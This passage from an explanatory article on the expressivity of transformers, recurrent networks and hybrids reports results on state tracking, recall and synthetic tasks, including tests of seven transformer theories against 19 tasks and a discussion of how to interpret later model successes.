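The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at retrieving a number from a list of names and telephone numbers, although Mamba had the lower perplexity on The Pile. Allen-Zhu similarly found that recurrent networks lose a birth year after 500 tokens of unrelated text, even though their state was again large enough to hold it.

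### A task that needs both abilities

Merrill and colleagues combined the two limits in one problem, called state-based recall, which requires both state tracking and recall. A short program defines a list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list. Many lines then swap the variables' values. To complete the last line, the model must give the bit at the position that one of the variables now holds.

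A hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers can provably solve the problem at any length. The recurrent layers can follow the swaps and attention can then look up the bit, or attention can fetch the five bits and the recurrent layers can swap them. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer can do this, and a recurrent network can only if its state grows in proportion to the input's length. With enough blank tokens added to the input, hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹, including working out whether a nested formula of "and" and "or" is true.

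Merrill and colleagues then trained four-layer networks of each design on all three tasks, tuning the settings for each design and reporting the best run. Random guessing scores 20% on state tracking and 50% on the other two.

| Task | Length | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 8 | 27.7% | 100% | 100% |
| State tracking | 128 | 23.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
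| Recall | 128 | 96.5% | 67.6% | 100% |
| State-based recall | 8 | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| State-based recall | 128 | 54.3% | 63.7% | 100% |

The results fit the pattern the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't fully explain them. The transformer failed at 8 swaps, whereas the four-layer transformers of He and colleagues tracked about 30 steps of a similar task. The recurrent network's state holds thousands of numbers, and 128 bits would fit into four. Both models failed well before the point where the proofs apply, so these are probably failures of learning, at least with this training recipe.

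A further experiment isolates the part of the design that matters. Standard Gated DeltaNet can blend two stored values but not swap them. If the state holds 3 and 7, the strongest blend leaves 5 and 5. Olmo Hybrid's version doubles one term in the update, which turns 3 and 7 into 7 and 3. Without the doubling, accuracy on 128 swaps fell from 100% to 22.3% for the recurrent network and to 36.3% for the hybrid, while recall hardly changed. This is strong evidence about architecture because the component's importance had been predicted from theory and nothing else in the network changed. It also shows that recurrent networks differ from one another. Mamba, for instance, is confined to TC⁰, as transformers are.

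It is less clear that the ability matters for ordinary text. Gated DeltaNet without the doubling scaled about as well in pretraining as the version with it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their explanation, and that something other than expressivity may be why the hybrid is more efficient.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Theorists have simplified the transformer in different ways to make proofs possible, so their theories disagree about what it can do. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, worked out what seven of them predict for 19 tasks, and then ran three experiments:

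- They trained four-layer transformers on inputs of one length, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of that length.
- They trained transformers on lengths up to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, trying 27 combinations of size and position encoding with five seeds each.
- They gave the tasks to five pretrained models, including GPT-5 from August 2025, with written reasoning switched off.

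A task counted as easy if some model got at least 90% of the way from chance to a perfect score at the greatest length. The table shows how many predictions each theory got right. The last row is for a baseline rule that calls every task hard.

| Theory | How it pictures a transformer | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention picks one earlier token | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
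| AC⁰ | Attention picks one token anywhere | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | A fixed-depth circuit that can count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A program that only counts earlier tokens of some kind | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | A short summary of earlier text plus a few looked-up tokens | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
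| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard to learn if small input changes flip the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Everything is hard" | | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best of the theories that cover all the tasks, but for pretrained models the baseline did better than every theory. TC⁰ and MPC did badly because they mostly identify tasks that a transformer can't do. Even when they don't rule a task out, a transformer may be unable to express a solution, or training may fail to find one.

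Theories made wrong predictions where their simplifications left out something that real attention does. Theories in which attention picks only a few tokens predict that a transformer can't tell whether most bits in a string are ones. But small transformers learned to do this, and could still do it on strings eight times as long as those they had trained on.

Conversely, C-RASP can count but can't look things up. It is the only theory that predicts failure on one-hop induction, where the model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and reports the symbol that came after it. In "a c b a d b", the previous b is followed by a, so the answer is a. But transformers learned this task at every length.

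#### Failures of learning

A second hop repeats the search from the new position. In the same string, the first hop reached an a, and an earlier a is followed by c, so the answer is c. Every theory except C-RASP predicts that two hops are easy, but the small transformers learned them only with 8 symbols and never learned three. More training might well have helped, since transformers in Allen-Zhu's experiments learned to follow chains of links after extensive training.

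Parity asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Transformers can express a solution, and there are only 256 possible strings of 8 bits. But after training on 65,536 examples of that length, the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% right on a sample of their own training data, so they had not even memorised the 256 answers. Predictions based on star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP were all correct about the failure, but they attribute it to the lack of a solution. Sensitivity is a more plausible explanation, because changing any single bit reverses the answer. The answers to similar inputs therefore don't help the network, and training has little to follow. The experiment used one design, one learning rate and 2,048 training steps, so another setup might succeed.

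Dyck-1 tests whether a model can follow nested brackets of one type by having it list which brackets could legally come next at each point. With unlimited nesting, the four-layer transformers solved it only up to 64 pairs. In the experiment on longer inputs, one of 135 runs, trained on at most 32 pairs, was still right at 256. That network had no position encoding, only a marker at the start of the text. So training can find a solution, though it rarely does. No single position encoding worked for every task, so a failure with one of them is weak evidence against transformers in general.

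On another task, the model reads a list of links between points and says whether it contains a particular link. Small transformers failed even with 8 links when they got feedback only on the final answer. They solved nearly all sizes once the researchers labelled every link as a match or not and put the question before the list. The researchers made these two changes together, but both were to the training examples, and the network stayed the same.

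### What synthetic tasks leave out

All these experiments avoid the mismatch between training and test data that complicates tests on natural text. One program generates both the training and the test items, so they share a vocabulary, format and difficulty, and the supply of examples is unlimited. If a network fails, the cause can't be a register missing from its training data. The exception is a test on inputs longer than those in training, which deliberately introduces a mismatch in length.

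However, a synthetic task can't show how often real text calls for the skill, or what a model learns when it trains on millions of other things at the same time. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained models failed to find the majority in long strings, which small transformers had learned to do, but could check whether a link was in a list, which small transformers had not learned without extra help. The weakness of recurrent networks at recall is better supported, because it appears both in artificial copying tasks and in models trained on ordinary text. For state tracking, the evidence so far comes mainly from artificial tasks.

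### When a later success refutes the limit

People who doubt that transformers have architectural limits often point out that later transformers have done things that transformers supposedly couldn't do. Sometimes this settles the question, because one counterexample disproves a claim that no network of a certain design can solve a task. For example, one successful run out of 135 is enough to show that transformers can handle Dyck-1 at the lengths tested.

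But a counterexample has to contradict the exact claim. An eight-layer network that tracks 64 steps doesn't refute a limit on networks of fixed depth, because it would still fail on a long enough input. A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't refute a limit on single passes. GPT-5 solved few of the tasks without written reasoning and most of them with it, up to the greatest length tested, which is consistent with the theory. A success can also rule out a strong claim but not a weaker one. Mamba learned to copy short strings perfectly, so training can find a solution, but it needed far more examples than the transformers.

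Outsiders usually can't check whether a commercial model's architecture explains its test results. If the model passes a test that an older transformer failed, it may have seen more text of the right kind, learned from examples written for that test, or had more layers. It may not even be a pure transformer, since several recent model families, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, mix recurrent layers with attention. Failures are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5's trouble with the majority task can't come from attention being unable to count, because four-layer transformers learned the task. But the cause could be how it splits text into tokens, its training data, or the training that turned it into an assistant, and only its developer could vary these one at a time.
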